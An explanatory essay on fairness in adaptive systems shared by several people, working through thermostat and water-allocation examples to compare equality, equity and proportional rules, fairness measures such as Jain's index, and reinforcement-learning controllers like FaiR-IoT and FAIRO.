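# Equity and equality in adaptive systems shared by several people

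## What is a shared adaptive system, and why does fairness arise in it?

A shared adaptive system is a machine or program that adjusts its behaviour with experience and whose decisions each affect several people at once. Examples include a learning thermostat in a family house, the control software of a water network that supplies several households from one source, and a teaching program that sets the lesson for a whole class. The people who depend on such a system often want different things from it at the same time, so its designers have to settle, openly or by default, whose wishes count and how much. Engineers and computer scientists have studied this problem mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Much of their disagreement is about equality (the same for everyone) and equity (fairness judged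 by how the decisions affect each person), which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

Assistants built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a recent example. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that serve a whole team and found that even leading models often failed to keep a stable order of priority when the team's requests conflicted. They argue that this is partly because developers typically reduce human preferences to one reward number during training, and so lose track of whose preferences they were. Their tests measured whether the assistants followed rules fixed in advance, such as letting a chief executive's instruction override an engineer's, but not how they treat people of equal standing.

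### Three people and one thermostat

Three people share a house with one thermostat. One is asleep and prefers 62 degrees Fahrenheit, one is working and prefers 67, and one is relaxing and prefers 77. These figures come from *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023), which simulated three occupants in a computer model of a house and assigned a preferred temperature to each activity. It counted an occupant as satisfied when the setting was within 2.5 degrees of their preference. No real tenants took part, so the numbers illustrate a conflict but are not evidence of what people prefer when they sleep or work.

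With that tolerance, no setting satisfies all three. A setting of 64.5 barely satisfies both the sleeper and the worker, since it is exactly 2.5 degrees from each one's preference. The relaxer needs at least 74.5, which is far outside the range the other two tolerate.

Reinforcement learning describes the situation in a handful of terms. The state is whatever the system takes into account about the present: here, the indoor temperature and what each person is doing. The action is what the system does next, such as setting 66 degrees. The reward is a number for how good the immediate result was. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state, and the return is the total reward that builds up over time under a policy:

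G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; the sums below leave it out. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that nobody tells the program which actions are right, so it has to find out by trying them. They also stress that an action changes the situations that follow as well as the immediate reward. For example, heating a room for an hour leaves the walls warm for the next hour.

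### From one reward to a list

In the standard theory the reward is a single number, so policies can be ranked by their return. With several people, it is natural to record a separate reward for each, so that both reward and return become lists with one entry per person. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) does this using the mathematics of multi-objective problems, where the entries can stand for criteria such as cost and duration, but it treats each entry as the benefit to one user.

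A drawback of the list, as Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) explain in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, is that lists have only a partial order. Suppose that the sleeper, the worker and the relaxer want 62, 67 and 77 during the same 30 hours of a month, and that each hour of satisfaction earns a person a reward of 1. Holding 64.5 throughout gives them returns of (30, 30, 0). Spending 15 hours at 64.5 and 15 at 77 gives (15, 15, 15). Neither list is at least as good as the other in every entry, so somebody has to supply a principle for choosing between them, and this is where fairness enters the mathematics.

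The usual principle is to add up the entries. The totals are 60 and 45, so a program that maximises the sum holds 64.5 for all 30 hours, and the relaxer never has a comfortable hour. The program contains no rule against the relaxer, but each hour that suits them takes a comfortable hour from each of the other two people, which lowers the sum however long the relaxer has already waited. Maximising the average gives the same result, because the average is the sum divided by three.

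Siddique and colleagues warned in 2020 that an efficient overall solution may sacrifice some users. In *FaiR-IoT*, Elmalaki (2021) found that a controller that maximised total reward in a simulated house could end up favouring one occupant, and compared this to the Matthew effect, the sociological term for the rich getting richer. Reuel and Ma describe the same pattern in teams of people and robots. An algorithm that allocates tasks with no fairness constraint learns who performs best and gives that worker as many tasks as possible, which may exhaust that worker and discourage everyone else.

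One way to help the neglected person is to give their reward extra weight. *FairDICE* (2025) describes the general method, which multiplies each person's reward by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single reward that ordinary methods can maximise. In the thermostat example, if the relaxer has a weight of w and the other two have a weight of 1 each, an hour at 64.5 earns 2 and an hour at 77 earns w. The program still holds 64.5 throughout if w is below 2, but holds 77 throughout if w is above 2, so the other two people get nothing. If w is exactly 2, every mixture earns the same total, and an even split has no advantage over either extreme. No fixed weight makes sharing the hours the single best policy, which supports the remark by Siddique and colleagues in the 2020 paper that a weighted sum gives no control over how balanced the results are.

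### Three forms of sharing

A shared thermostat sets one temperature for everybody. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from dividing a limited resource among several people and from choosing one item from a list on behalf of a group. The type of arrangement determines which kinds of compromise are possible.

When the system sets a number, it can pick a value between the ones people want, but a midpoint may not please the people on either side. The midpoint between 62 and 77 degrees is 69.5, which is 7.5 degrees from what the sleeper and the relaxer each want, though it happens to suit the worker.

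Water is different because people can receive different amounts at the same time. Zhao and colleagues simulated a network in which three households drew on a supply equal to one and a half times the largest single demand, which was too little for all three. The shared decision was how to split it. They counted a household as satisfied if it could cover about 80 percent of its demand. Giving more water to one household leaves less for the others, but a household can be partly satisfied, and each household's tank stores some water for the next day.

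A system that chooses from a list of actions cannot pick a midpoint between them. One example is a virtual-reality lesson for three simulated learners, modelled on data from 15 people who differed in how well they tolerated the headset. The system could give the whole group a break, turn virtual reality on or turn it off. A learner who loses out in one round can therefore be compensated only in later ones.

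### How people vary

Preferences would be easier to reconcile if they stayed put. Elmalaki sorts the ways in which they do not into three kinds.

Intra-human variability is change in one person over time. Someone in the same mood and doing the same thing may still want a different temperature next week, so a policy that the system learns once and never updates will become outdated. Inter-human variability is difference between people. Two people doing the same desk work in the same room may feel the cold differently. (The abstract of *FaiR-IoT* swaps these two labels, but the body of the paper uses them as defined here, as do Reuel and Ma.) In a simulated collision-warning system for cars, Elmalaki varied how long the program waited before acting and before judging the result. The timing that worked best for an aggressive driver was the worst for a moderate one.

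Multi-human variability arises when people share the space. When the thermostat adapts to one occupant, it changes the room for the others. In principle, a designer can handle the first two kinds of variability by learning a separate model of each person. Better models do not remove multi-human variability, because the three occupants still share one thermostat even if each is modeled perfectly.

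The figures 62, 67 and 77 depend on what people are doing, not on who they are. Someone who is asleep tonight may be doing housework tomorrow and want 72. The person whose needs are easiest to meet alongside someone else's therefore changes during the day. Elmalaki warns that a policy that seems fair in one season can become discriminatory in the next as routines change.

### One decision or many

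Reuel and Ma observe that research on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on one-shot decisions. In the standard example, a model scores a loan applicant, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and the researcher checks whether the model's errors fall evenly across groups. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) object in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that real lending is a sequence of decisions. Each approval produces data that shapes later approvals, but a refusal produces none because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Banks therefore know little about groups they have long excluded, and that uncertainty can keep those groups excluded.

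Loan decisions and thermostat adjustments are both made repeatedly, but they differ in whether the same people return. A rejected applicant may never apply again, so a better policy next year may help only somebody else. The same three occupants share the thermostat every day, so a loss to one of them today can be made up to that person later.

Responding to earlier inequities requires a record of them. After ten hours at 64.5 degrees, the returns are (10, 10, 0), but a policy whose state holds only the temperature and the current activities responds as it did in the first hour. Siddique, Li and Cao add each user's accumulated reward to the state so that the policy can take earlier inequities into account. Ten hours at 77 would then bring the returns to (10, 10, 10). The FAIRO algorithm of Zhao and colleagues likewise keeps a history of how often the setting has suited each occupant. A rule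 without memory could choose between 64.5 and 77 by tossing a coin each hour. This evens out the returns on average, but it doesn't compensate anyone for a run of unlucky tosses.

Compensation also has to come while the person can use it. If the relaxer has gone to bed by the time the setting reaches 77, those hours are useless or even harmful to them. Learning also burdens people, because the program must sometimes try an action to learn how well it works. In a house, such an experiment can leave somebody cold. Lee and colleagues note that for a lender, it can mean refusing somebody who the model predicts will repay.

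### Measuring how uneven the returns are

Two measures recur in this research. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For n people with returns x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄,

CV = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n ] ÷ x̄

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is zero when everyone has the same amount and grows as the amounts spread out. Dividing by the mean makes it independent of the unit of measurement, unlike the variance. In *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) give the example of payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars, whose variance is 4 when measured in dollars and 40,000 when measured in cents.

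Their own measure, now known as Jain's fairness index, runs the other way, with 1 for perfect equality:

J = (Σxᵢ)² ÷ (n × Σxᵢ²)

For the returns (30, 30, 0), the mean is 20 and the squared deviations are 100, 100 and 400. Their average is 200, so the standard deviation is 14.1 and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.71. Jain's index (J) is 60² ÷ (3 × 1,800), or 0.67. Each measure can be calculated from the other, since J = 1/(1 + CV²).

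| Policy over 30 hours | Sleeper | Worker | Relaxer | Total | CV | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.5 throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 15 hours at 64.5, 15 at 77 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 77 throughout | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1.41 | 0.33 |

Some authors, including Elmalaki, divide by n − 1 instead of n. This changes 0.71 to 0.87 and removes the simple relationship with Jain's index. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

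When some people receive equal amounts and the rest receive nothing, the index equals the share of people who receive something. In an example from Jain and colleagues, 20 dollars is divided among 100 people, and giving ten of them 2 dollars each scores 0.10. The 0.67 above comes from serving two of three occupants. The lowest possible score for n people is 1/n, or 0.33 for three people, so a score of 0.67 can look respectable even when one person has nothing. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) lists current uses of the index in sharing out network capacity, balancing loads between computers and controlling congestion.

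Neither measure reflects how well off people are, so returns of (1, 1, 1) and (15, 15, 15) both score perfectly. Both measures also depend on which hours are counted. If we add ten hours in which all three people are asleep and content at 62, (30, 30, 0) becomes (40, 40, 10). Jain's index rises from 0.67 to 0.82, although the relaxer is still 30 hours behind.

The choice of what to count matters even more, and Jain and colleagues deliberately leave it to the designer. In their model of a computer network, users with unequal quotas of data in transit all have the same response time, so an index based on response time is 1. The amount of data they get through is proportional to their quotas, so an index based on that amount can fall as low as 0.75 if the largest quota is three times the smallest. The same choice arises with the thermostat. Elmalaki applied the coefficient of variation to the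 weight each occupant's wish carried in the setting, whereas the table above counts the hours in which the setting suited them.

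## How does equity differ from equal treatment and from equal outcomes?

Equal treatment means giving everyone the same share, turns or weight. Equal outcomes mean that everyone ends up equally well off on some stated measure. The meaning of equity is less settled, but in its oldest sense it is a share in proportion to what a person has done, needs or is owed, which can require both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. Engineers who design shared systems mostly use the word differently.

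### Shares in proportion

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that a distribution is just when people's shares are proportional to their claims, so someone whose claim is twice as large should get twice as much. He thought quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal shares, so in his view equal treatment can be unjust.

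The proportion does not determine what makes one claim twice as large as another. Aristotle thought that everyone agrees shares should be based on merit, but that people disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy identify it with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Similarly, in a shared house, the person who pays most of the heating bill and the person who is home all day could both agree that influence over the thermostat should be proportional, but each could conclude that they should have most of it.

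Psychologists know the idea mainly through Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*. J. Stacy Adams worked at General Electric and wanted to explain when employees feel unfairly paid. He called what a person brings to a job "inputs" (effort, training, seniority) and what the person gets from it "outcomes" (pay, status, perks). People compare their own inputs and outcomes with someone else's, usually a co-worker's. *Equity Theory*, a summary from Newcastle University, puts this as a comparison of ratios, which is also how Adams wrote it in 1965. Equity holds when

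O₁ ÷ I₁ = O₂ ÷ I₂

where O stands for each person's outcomes and I for their inputs.

The 1963 version was rougher and graded inequity from 0 to 2. Someone who works hard for low pay scores 2 next to a colleague who earns a lot for little effort, 1 next to a colleague who works equally hard for high pay, and 0 next to one who also works hard for low pay. An employer who underpays everybody to the same degree therefore causes no inequity in this sense. Overpayment does cause inequity, but Adams expected people to tolerate more of it than of underpayment, because they can attribute it to good luck. He admitted that he had no direct, reliable evidence for this.

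Adams was describing what people feel, which may differ from what they deserve. An input counts if the person who has it thinks it is relevant. He retold the case of bank clerks born in Paris who resented earning the same as colleagues from the provinces for identical work, because they thought, though the bank did not, that a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. He also cited a 1958 study of Japanese factories, where pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and very little on productivity. Adams thought the theory covered any exchange, including between husband and wife, so in principle it covers a household with a thermostat. A designer applying it there would still have to decide which contributions count without help from the theory.

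### Equity, equality and need as rival rules

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch recalled in a memoir that he became "quite dissatisfied" with equity theory, then the dominant approach, while reviewing research for two papers on justice. One of them, "Equity, Equality, and Need" (1975), treated equity, or proportional reward, as one rule among several. Deutsch expected groups to favour equity when they aim for productivity, equal shares when they aim for good relations, and distribution by need when they aim for their members' welfare. *From principles to practice* (2025) still lists need, equality and merit as the core principles in people's judgements of fairness.

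Kazemi, Eek and Gärling (2017), in *Equity, Equal Shares or Equal Final Outcomes?*, tested Deutsch's predictions on 60 people, nearly all women students. Each participant acted as a group's leader and divided 240 Swedish kronor among the four other members. Every member had started with 60 kronor and put a different amount into a joint account. The table gives the payout under each rule, with the member's final holding in brackets.

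| Member | Put in | Kept | Equity | Equal shares | Equal final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 0 (60) | 60 (120) | 30 (90) |
| B | 60 | 0 | 120 (120) | 60 (60) | 90 (90) |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 (80) | 60 (100) | 50 (90) |
| D | 40 | 20 | 80 (100) | 60 (80) | 70 (90) |

Equal shares leave A, who contributed nothing, with twice as much as B, who contributed everything. Equity in Adams's sense reverses their positions. Equalizing final outcomes means paying people different amounts so that everyone ends with 90.

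The researchers told a third of the participants that the group's goal was productivity, a third that it was harmony and a third that it was concern for one another. Fifty-two people followed one of the rules exactly. Of the 15 in the productivity condition, 9 chose equity, as Deutsch would have predicted. He would have expected equal shares in the harmony condition, but only 1 of the 18 chose them and 14 chose equal final outcomes. Equal final outcomes were also the most common choice under social concern, chosen by 10 of the 19.

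This is decent evidence that a group's purpose affects which rule people prefer, but it is a weak test of whether they want to allocate by need. B had the least money left because B had contributed the most, so equalizing final outcomes meant paying B the most. A participant who wanted to reward contributions mildly could have picked the same column as one who wanted to help whoever had least.

### Ninety litres for three households

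Economists call it a claims problem when several people have claims on something and there is not enough to meet them all. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the rules for solving such problems. Suppose three households need 20, 40 and 120 litres of water a day, but the supply is 90 litres, half of their total need.

| Rule | Small (needs 20) | Middle (needs 40) | Large (needs 120) | Share of need met |
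|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30, of which 10 wasted | 30 | 30 | 100%, 75%, 25% |
| Constrained equal awards | 20 | 35 | 35 | 100%, 88%, 29% |
| Proportional division | 10 | 20 | 60 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 5 | 85 | 0%, 13%, 71% |

The equal split is equal treatment in its plainest form. The middle and large households can fairly object to it, because 10 litres go to waste while they are short, and the small household would lose nothing by giving them up. (When people are competing for something indivisible, such as a job, equal treatment has to take another form. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) defines it as an unbiased lottery.)

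Constrained equal awards removes the waste. *The Lexmax Rule for Bankruptcy Problems* describes the rule as one that "seeks to give the same amount to each claimant" as long as that amount does not exceed the claim. The small household takes its 20 litres, and the other two split the remaining 70 equally. This is still equal treatment, with a cap. However, the large household gets less than a third of what it needs, while the small one gets everything it needs.

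Proportional division applies Aristotle's rule, with need as the claim. The supply is half the total need, so each household gets half of what it needs. The small household can object that losing 10 of its 20 litres may cut into drinking water, whereas a household that normally uses 120 has more to spare. It may also suspect the large household of exaggerating. If the large household says it needs 240 litres, its share rises from 60 to 72 and the others fall to 6 and 12. Under constrained equal awards, the large household would gain nothing from the same lie.

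Constrained equal losses divides the shortage instead of the water. The households are 90 litres short in total, which would be 30 each, but the small one has only 20 to lose, so it gets nothing and the other two go short by 35 litres each. The idea is equal sacrifice, measured from what each household could have claimed. A tax built on the same rule would charge everyone the same sum, up to their whole income. The small household has the strongest complaint under any of the four rules, since it has no water at all. A household also gains most from exaggerating its claim under this rule. If the large household claimed 240 litres, it would get the whole supply.

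How much weight these complaints deserve depends on why the needs differ. Suppose the households have one, two and six members, each of whom needs 20 litres. Proportional division then treats people equally by giving each of them 10 litres, while an equal split between households gives 30 litres to the person living alone and 5 to each member of the largest household. If the household asking for the most water is instead one person with a big lawn, its claim looks much weaker. According to *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Miller distinguishes a claim to have one's needs met from a claim to have one's preferences satisfied, and holds that the first usually has priority, though not absolutely.

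None of the four rules depends on who paid for the water. Suppose the small household paid half the cost of the pump, the middle one a third and the large one a sixth. Adams's rule, with money as the only input, would give them 45, 30 and 15 litres. The small household would get more than twice what it needs, and the large one an eighth of what it needs. Division in proportion to need and division in proportion to contribution have the same form, and both can be called equity, but here they give nearly opposite results.

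### Equality of what?

Most of these rules make something equal. The equal split equalises litres, proportional division equalises the share of need met, and constrained equal losses equalises the shortfall as far as possible. Adams's rule equalises what people get for each unit they put in. Calling a division equal is therefore not enough to identify the rule behind it.

In his lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) considered two people who divide an income between them, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much benefit from any given amount as the other. For example, suppose the total income is 90, and an income of x gives the disabled person a benefit of √x and the other person 2√x. The square root means that each extra unit of income adds less benefit than the one before.

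Maximising the total benefit gives the disabled person an income of 18 and the other person 72. Utilitarians can describe this as equal treatment, because the last unit of income benefits each person equally. Sen objected that it leaves the disabled person with both less income and less benefit from it. Equalising each person's total benefit instead gives the disabled person 72 and the other person 18. The philosopher John Rawls judged advantage by primary goods, which include rights, opportunities and income. His theory does not adjust for the disability, so each person gets 45. All three divisions are equal in some respect.

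Sen considered all of them inadequate. If benefit is the measure, people who need champagne and caviar to feel as content as others do with a sandwich and beer have a claim to more income, while a disabled person with a cheerful temperament may have no claim to extra help. Measuring goods does not account for how people's needs vary with their health, work, climate and body size. He proposed looking instead at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about and get enough to eat.

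His objections to benefit apply directly to a thermostat that equalises how often its users are satisfied. An occupant who is comfortable anywhere between 60 and 80 degrees is satisfied nearly all the time and so has almost no claim on the system, while a fussy occupant who accepts only half a degree either way has a strong claim. The simulated house in FAIRO avoided this problem because its occupants all had the same tolerance. A satisfaction rate also doesn't distinguish someone who likes a warm room from someone whose illness makes a cold one dangerous.

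### What reinforcement-learning researchers mean by equity

Zhao and colleagues use "equality" to mean fairness in decisions and "equity" to mean fairness in the impact of decisions. They describe equity as allocating resources to people to support their success, which sounds like Deutsch's rule of need. However, the goal in their formulas is for everyone's history of satisfied and unsatisfied moments to look the same.

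By the 80 percent threshold that Zhao and colleagues used, the large household in the water example would need 96 litres to count as satisfied, which is more than the whole supply. If we ignore stored water, the three households can have matching results on a given day only if none of them is satisfied. Proportional division does this by giving everyone 50 percent. Constrained equal awards would satisfy two households, so by this measure proportional division makes those two worse off and nobody better off.

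A companion paper, *FinA* (Zhao and Elmalaki, 2023), is closer to Adams in its motivation. It cites equity theory on the grounds that people are more willing to go along with a system they see as equitable. Its formulas, however, compare how much harm the system's decisions do to each person and include no term for what anyone contributes.

A second sense comes from researchers who score a whole group with a welfare function, a formula that turns the list of individual returns into one number. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) explains that equity in this literature means respecting the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, does not make things worse. The principle rules out some rankings of distributions but does not determine which distribution is best, and it does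 not depend on how people came to be better or worse off. In the experiment by Kazemi and colleagues, B had put in everything and A nothing, and payment by contribution left A with 60 kronor and B with 120. Moving 10 kronor from B to A cannot make things worse by the Pigou-Dalton principle, but it creates an inequity by Adams's rule.

Nguyen and colleagues use "equity" in a third way, to mean that agents with equal entitlement end up with nearly equal outcomes, within a set tolerance around the average. This covers the half of Aristotle's rule about what equals should get, but not the half about what people with unequal claims should get. The teams of agents they study are interchangeable apart from their results.

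The first and third of these senses are both equality of outcome. Zhao and colleagues equalise satisfaction rates, and Nguyen and colleagues equalise returns. Equalising satisfaction rates improves on giving everyone the same 30 litres because it takes individual differences into account: people want different things and may need different amounts of water to be equally satisfied. But every equal-outcome rule accounts for such differences if it measures something other than the resource itself. In Sen's example, equalising benefit also produced very unequal incomes.

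Adams's proportional rule also equalises something, namely a ratio, but it differs from all three versions because it needs a second fact about each person, their contribution. If two people who are otherwise alike exchange contributions, Adams's rule requires them to exchange shares as well. The exchange does not change the satisfaction records in FAIRO or the result of applying the Pigou-Dalton principle. Nor does it change what the definition used by Nguyen and colleagues requires, unless contributions count towards entitlement, in which case the two people were not equals and the definition never applied to them.

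Economists also use "equity" more broadly. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) separate efficiency, which is about how to reach a state where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, from equity, which is about which of those states to prefer. In the water example, the equal split is inefficient because it wastes 10 litres. The other three rules are efficient, so choosing among them is a question of equity. Rosenfeld and Xu call that choice inherently subjective because it requires a value judgement.

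### Should researchers keep the word?

The best reason to keep the term "equity" is that it directs attention to effects. Thirty litres cover all of one household's need and a quarter of another's, and a designer who checks only that the shares are equal will miss this. "Equality" would not be clearer, as Sen's lecture shows. Economists have also long used "equity" in their broad sense and are unlikely to stop.

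The objection is that readers from different fields will expect "equity" to mean different things. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (2024), a laboratory study of how people divide resources, defines equity as strict proportionality between contributions and allocations. A psychologist used to that definition would expect an equitable thermostat to favour whoever pays the heating bill, but FAIRO does not take the bill into account. The meaning can shift even within one article. *Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)* (2020) gives "equity" as one way of expressing the equality principle, contrasts the two principles a few sentences later, and criticises economists for not setting out the equity principle clearly.

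The word "equity" also expresses approval, which makes it a poor name for a formula. Few people oppose equity, but many would object to a water system that scores as equitable because it satisfies nobody. "Equity" works better as the name of a question, as Rosenfeld and Xu use it, with each formula named after the quantity it equalises. A tenant who is told that the thermostat equalises satisfaction rates, and not just that it is equitable, can work out roughly what it will do and argue that it should do something else.

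## Is it fair to give everyone equal turns or equal influence?

A designer can give everyone who shares a thermostat an equal say through one vote each, an equal weight in an average, or an equal number of turns at choosing the temperature. These methods produce quite different temperatures, even though each follows what looks like the safest rule, that nobody gets more say than anyone else.

### Averaging and taking turns

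Zhao and colleagues compared their algorithm with two baselines, averaging and turn-taking. Averaging sets the thermostat to the mean of what people want, which for the sleeper, the worker and the relaxer is (62 + 67 + 77) ÷ 3, or 68.7 degrees. With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, only the worker is comfortable, at 1.7 degrees from the temperature they want, while the sleeper is 6.7 degrees away and the relaxer 8.3. This remains true for as long as their wishes stay the same, even though all three have equal influence on the setting.

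The worker benefits only because the mean happens to fall close to 67. If the worker goes to bed and wants 62 as well, the mean drops to 67, which is 5 degrees too warm for two people and 10 degrees too cold for the third, so nobody is comfortable. Averaging also rewards people who exaggerate, because an extreme request moves the mean towards it.

Round robin cycles through each person's preferred setting, 62, 67 and 77. Each setting suits only the person who chose it, so each person is comfortable a third of the time. Over 30 hours, everyone gets a return of 10. This is equal but wasteful, because splitting the same hours evenly between 64.5 and 77 would give everyone 15.

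The waste comes from people using their turns only for themselves. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) analyses an alternative called the Conditional Utilitarian rule, in which each of n people controls 1/n of the decisions and uses them for whichever of their acceptable options the most other people also like. The sleeper and the worker would both choose 64.5, and the relaxer would choose 77. The returns would be (20, 20, 10), so the sleeper and the worker do twice as well as under round robin and the relaxer does no worse.

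The value of a turn also depends on when it comes. An hourly rotation among three people gives each of them the same clock hours every day, because 24 is a multiple of three. Someone who relaxes at home only between 7 and 9 in the evening might never have a turn then. If their turn comes at 3 a.m. instead, when everyone is asleep and wants 62 degrees, it is used up on a decision nobody disputes. *Perpetual Voting* (2021), which studies groups that vote repeatedly, discusses a principle that would prevent this, which is that unanimous decisions should not affect other decisions. A rotation violates this principle unless it skips uncontested hours.

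Turns can also be too short. In the FAIRO simulation, each turn lasted six minutes, and Zhao and colleagues judged satisfaction by comparing the temperature a person wanted with the thermostat setting, not the room temperature. Six minutes with the thermostat set to 77 therefore counted as a success for the relaxer even if the room had barely begun to warm up.

### Why equal turns favour common tastes

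Suppose again that two people want 62 and one wants 77. Under round robin, the thermostat is at 62 two thirds of the time, and each sleeper benefits from the other's turn. Over 30 hours, each sleeper gets 20 comfortable hours and the relaxer gets 10, although everyone has had ten turns. In a house of ten people where nine want 62, the nine would be comfortable for 27 hours and the tenth for 3.

The table compares four rules, each of which would give the same result if any two people exchanged places. It shows comfortable hours out of 30, assuming that people vote for any setting within their tolerance.

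| Rule | Wishes of 62, 67 and 77 | Wishes of 62, 62 and 77 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, most votes wins | 30, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 0 |
| Equal weight in an average | 0, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Equal turns (round robin) | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 10 |
| Equal turns, used considerately | 20, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 10 |

It is debatable whether the advantage of common tastes is unfair. Turns protect the minority better than voting does. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that under majority rule a fixed bloc of 51 percent gets its way in every decision, and argues that a group's share of control over decisions should match its share of the voters. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week and always end up at the pizza place if they vote. If they took turns, the friends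 who dislike pizza would sometimes get to choose. Taking turns also limits how long anyone has to wait, which in a house of three is two turns.

The relaxer can reply that the sleepers get twice as many comfortable hours only because they happen to agree with each other. An egalitarian rule would split the time evenly between 62 and 77, so each of the three would be comfortable for 15 hours. But Aziz and colleagues explain that this rule treats a group with identical tastes as if it were one person. If one of the sleepers stopped expressing a preference, nothing would change. Aziz and colleagues think this makes sense when a club has to offer its members important training, but not when a television station is dividing up its airtime, where the number of people who share a preference should matter.

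A thermostat could be either kind of case. If the relaxer just enjoys a warm living room, it seems reasonable for two people's wishes to count for more than one's. But 10 hours out of 30 may be too few if the relaxer has an illness that makes the cold dangerous, no matter how many people want 62 degrees.

### How FaiR-IoT learns whose wishes to follow

Averaging and round robin both fix each person's influence in advance. FaiR-IoT, Elmalaki's 2021 controller, learns how much influence to give each person, using three kinds of learning program that work together.

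Each occupant has a personal learner, which finds the setting that suits that person for each combination of activity and indoor temperature. It scores settings by predicted mean vote, a standard estimate of how warm or cold people feel, from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot).

Each person also has a second learner, called the governor, that adjusts the timing of the first. It controls how often the setting changes and how long the program waits before evaluating the result, because people and buildings respond at different speeds. In the simulated house, it could set the time between changes from 12 to 96 minutes and the wait before each evaluation from 1 to 3 hours.

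The third learner, the mediator, serves the whole house by giving each personal learner's choice a weight and setting the thermostat to the weighted average. If the choices are 72, 75 and 78 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the average is 73.2, and the thermostat goes to 73. The mediator passes the actual setting to the personal learners so that they learn from its effects without attributing them to the settings they chose. The weights come in steps of 0.2 and add up to 1, which leaves 21 combinations for three people. None of these gives everyone a third, so the mediator can equalise influence only over time.

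To measure how evenly the mediator has spread its weights, Elmalaki defines a "utility" for each person. Despite the name, it records influence and not benefit:

u = (1/t) × Σ (j/t) × wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the person's weight at step j, and t is the current step. The factor j/t makes recent weights count for more. Suppose one occupant has all the weight for the first five steps and another has it for the next five. After the tenth step, their utilities are 0.15 and 0.40, so the first occupant counts as behind even though both have had five turns.

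Elmalaki then calculates the coefficient of variation of these utilities, in the version that divides by n − 1. For three people it runs from zero to 1.73, the value when one person has had all the influence. The mediator's reward combines this measure with comfort:

reward = (1 − ζ) × (gain in comfort) + ζ × (gain in fairness)

The coefficient of variation measures fairness, and a lower value is fairer. The designer sets a weight, ζ (zeta), from 0, where only the group's comfort counts, to 1, where only an even spread of influence counts.

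### What happened in the simulated house

Because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented experiments with real people, Elmalaki simulated three occupants over five working days in winter. One exercised before leaving for work, one was less active, and one spent more time at home.

With ζ at 0, the mediator converged on weights of (0, 0, 1) after about 3,000 rounds of learning, so the thermostat responded only to the third occupant. Elmalaki had tried every combination of weights beforehand, and this one produced the most total comfort. She says this is because the third occupant was home the most, and keeping that person comfortable therefore added the most to the total.

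With ζ at 0.5, the mediator no longer settled on one combination of weights but moved between six, including (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), so that priority passed from one occupant to another. The coefficient of variation improved by a factor of about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude). However, overall comfort now rose and fell with the weights instead of staying at its maximum, and (0.8, 0.2, 0) was one of the two worst combinations for it.

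The improvement may not carry over to other houses. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues, including Elmalaki, measured a coefficient of variation above 0.6 for FaiR-IoT and about 0.15 for FAIRO.

Elmalaki also compared FaiR-IoT with a thermostat fixed at one temperature, perhaps the simplest form of equal treatment. FaiR-IoT performed 42 percent better than a thermostat fixed at 70 degrees and 59 percent better than one fixed at 76. It spent most of its time at either 70 or 76 degrees, so much of the gain must have come from choosing when to switch.

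The mediator may not have been wrong to favour the third occupant, because someone who is home all day has more at stake in the temperature than someone who is out at work. Elmalaki's utility formula doesn't include whether a person is at home, so weight given to an absent occupant counts as much as weight given to one who is at home and cold. Counting influence only while people are at home would better test whether the mediator neglects anyone.

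### Equal influence is not equal comfort

Plain averaging gets a perfect score on Elmalaki's measure. Every occupant has a weight of one third at every step, so the coefficient of variation of the weights is zero. But when the occupants' preferred temperatures are 62, 67 and 77, they get 0, 30 and 0 comfortable hours respectively. Applying the same formula to those hours gives 1.73, the worst possible result for three people.

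Equal comfort can require unequal influence. If two people want 62 degrees and one wants 77, all three can have 15 comfortable hours out of 30 only if the person who wants 77 gets half of the turns, leaving a quarter for each of the others.

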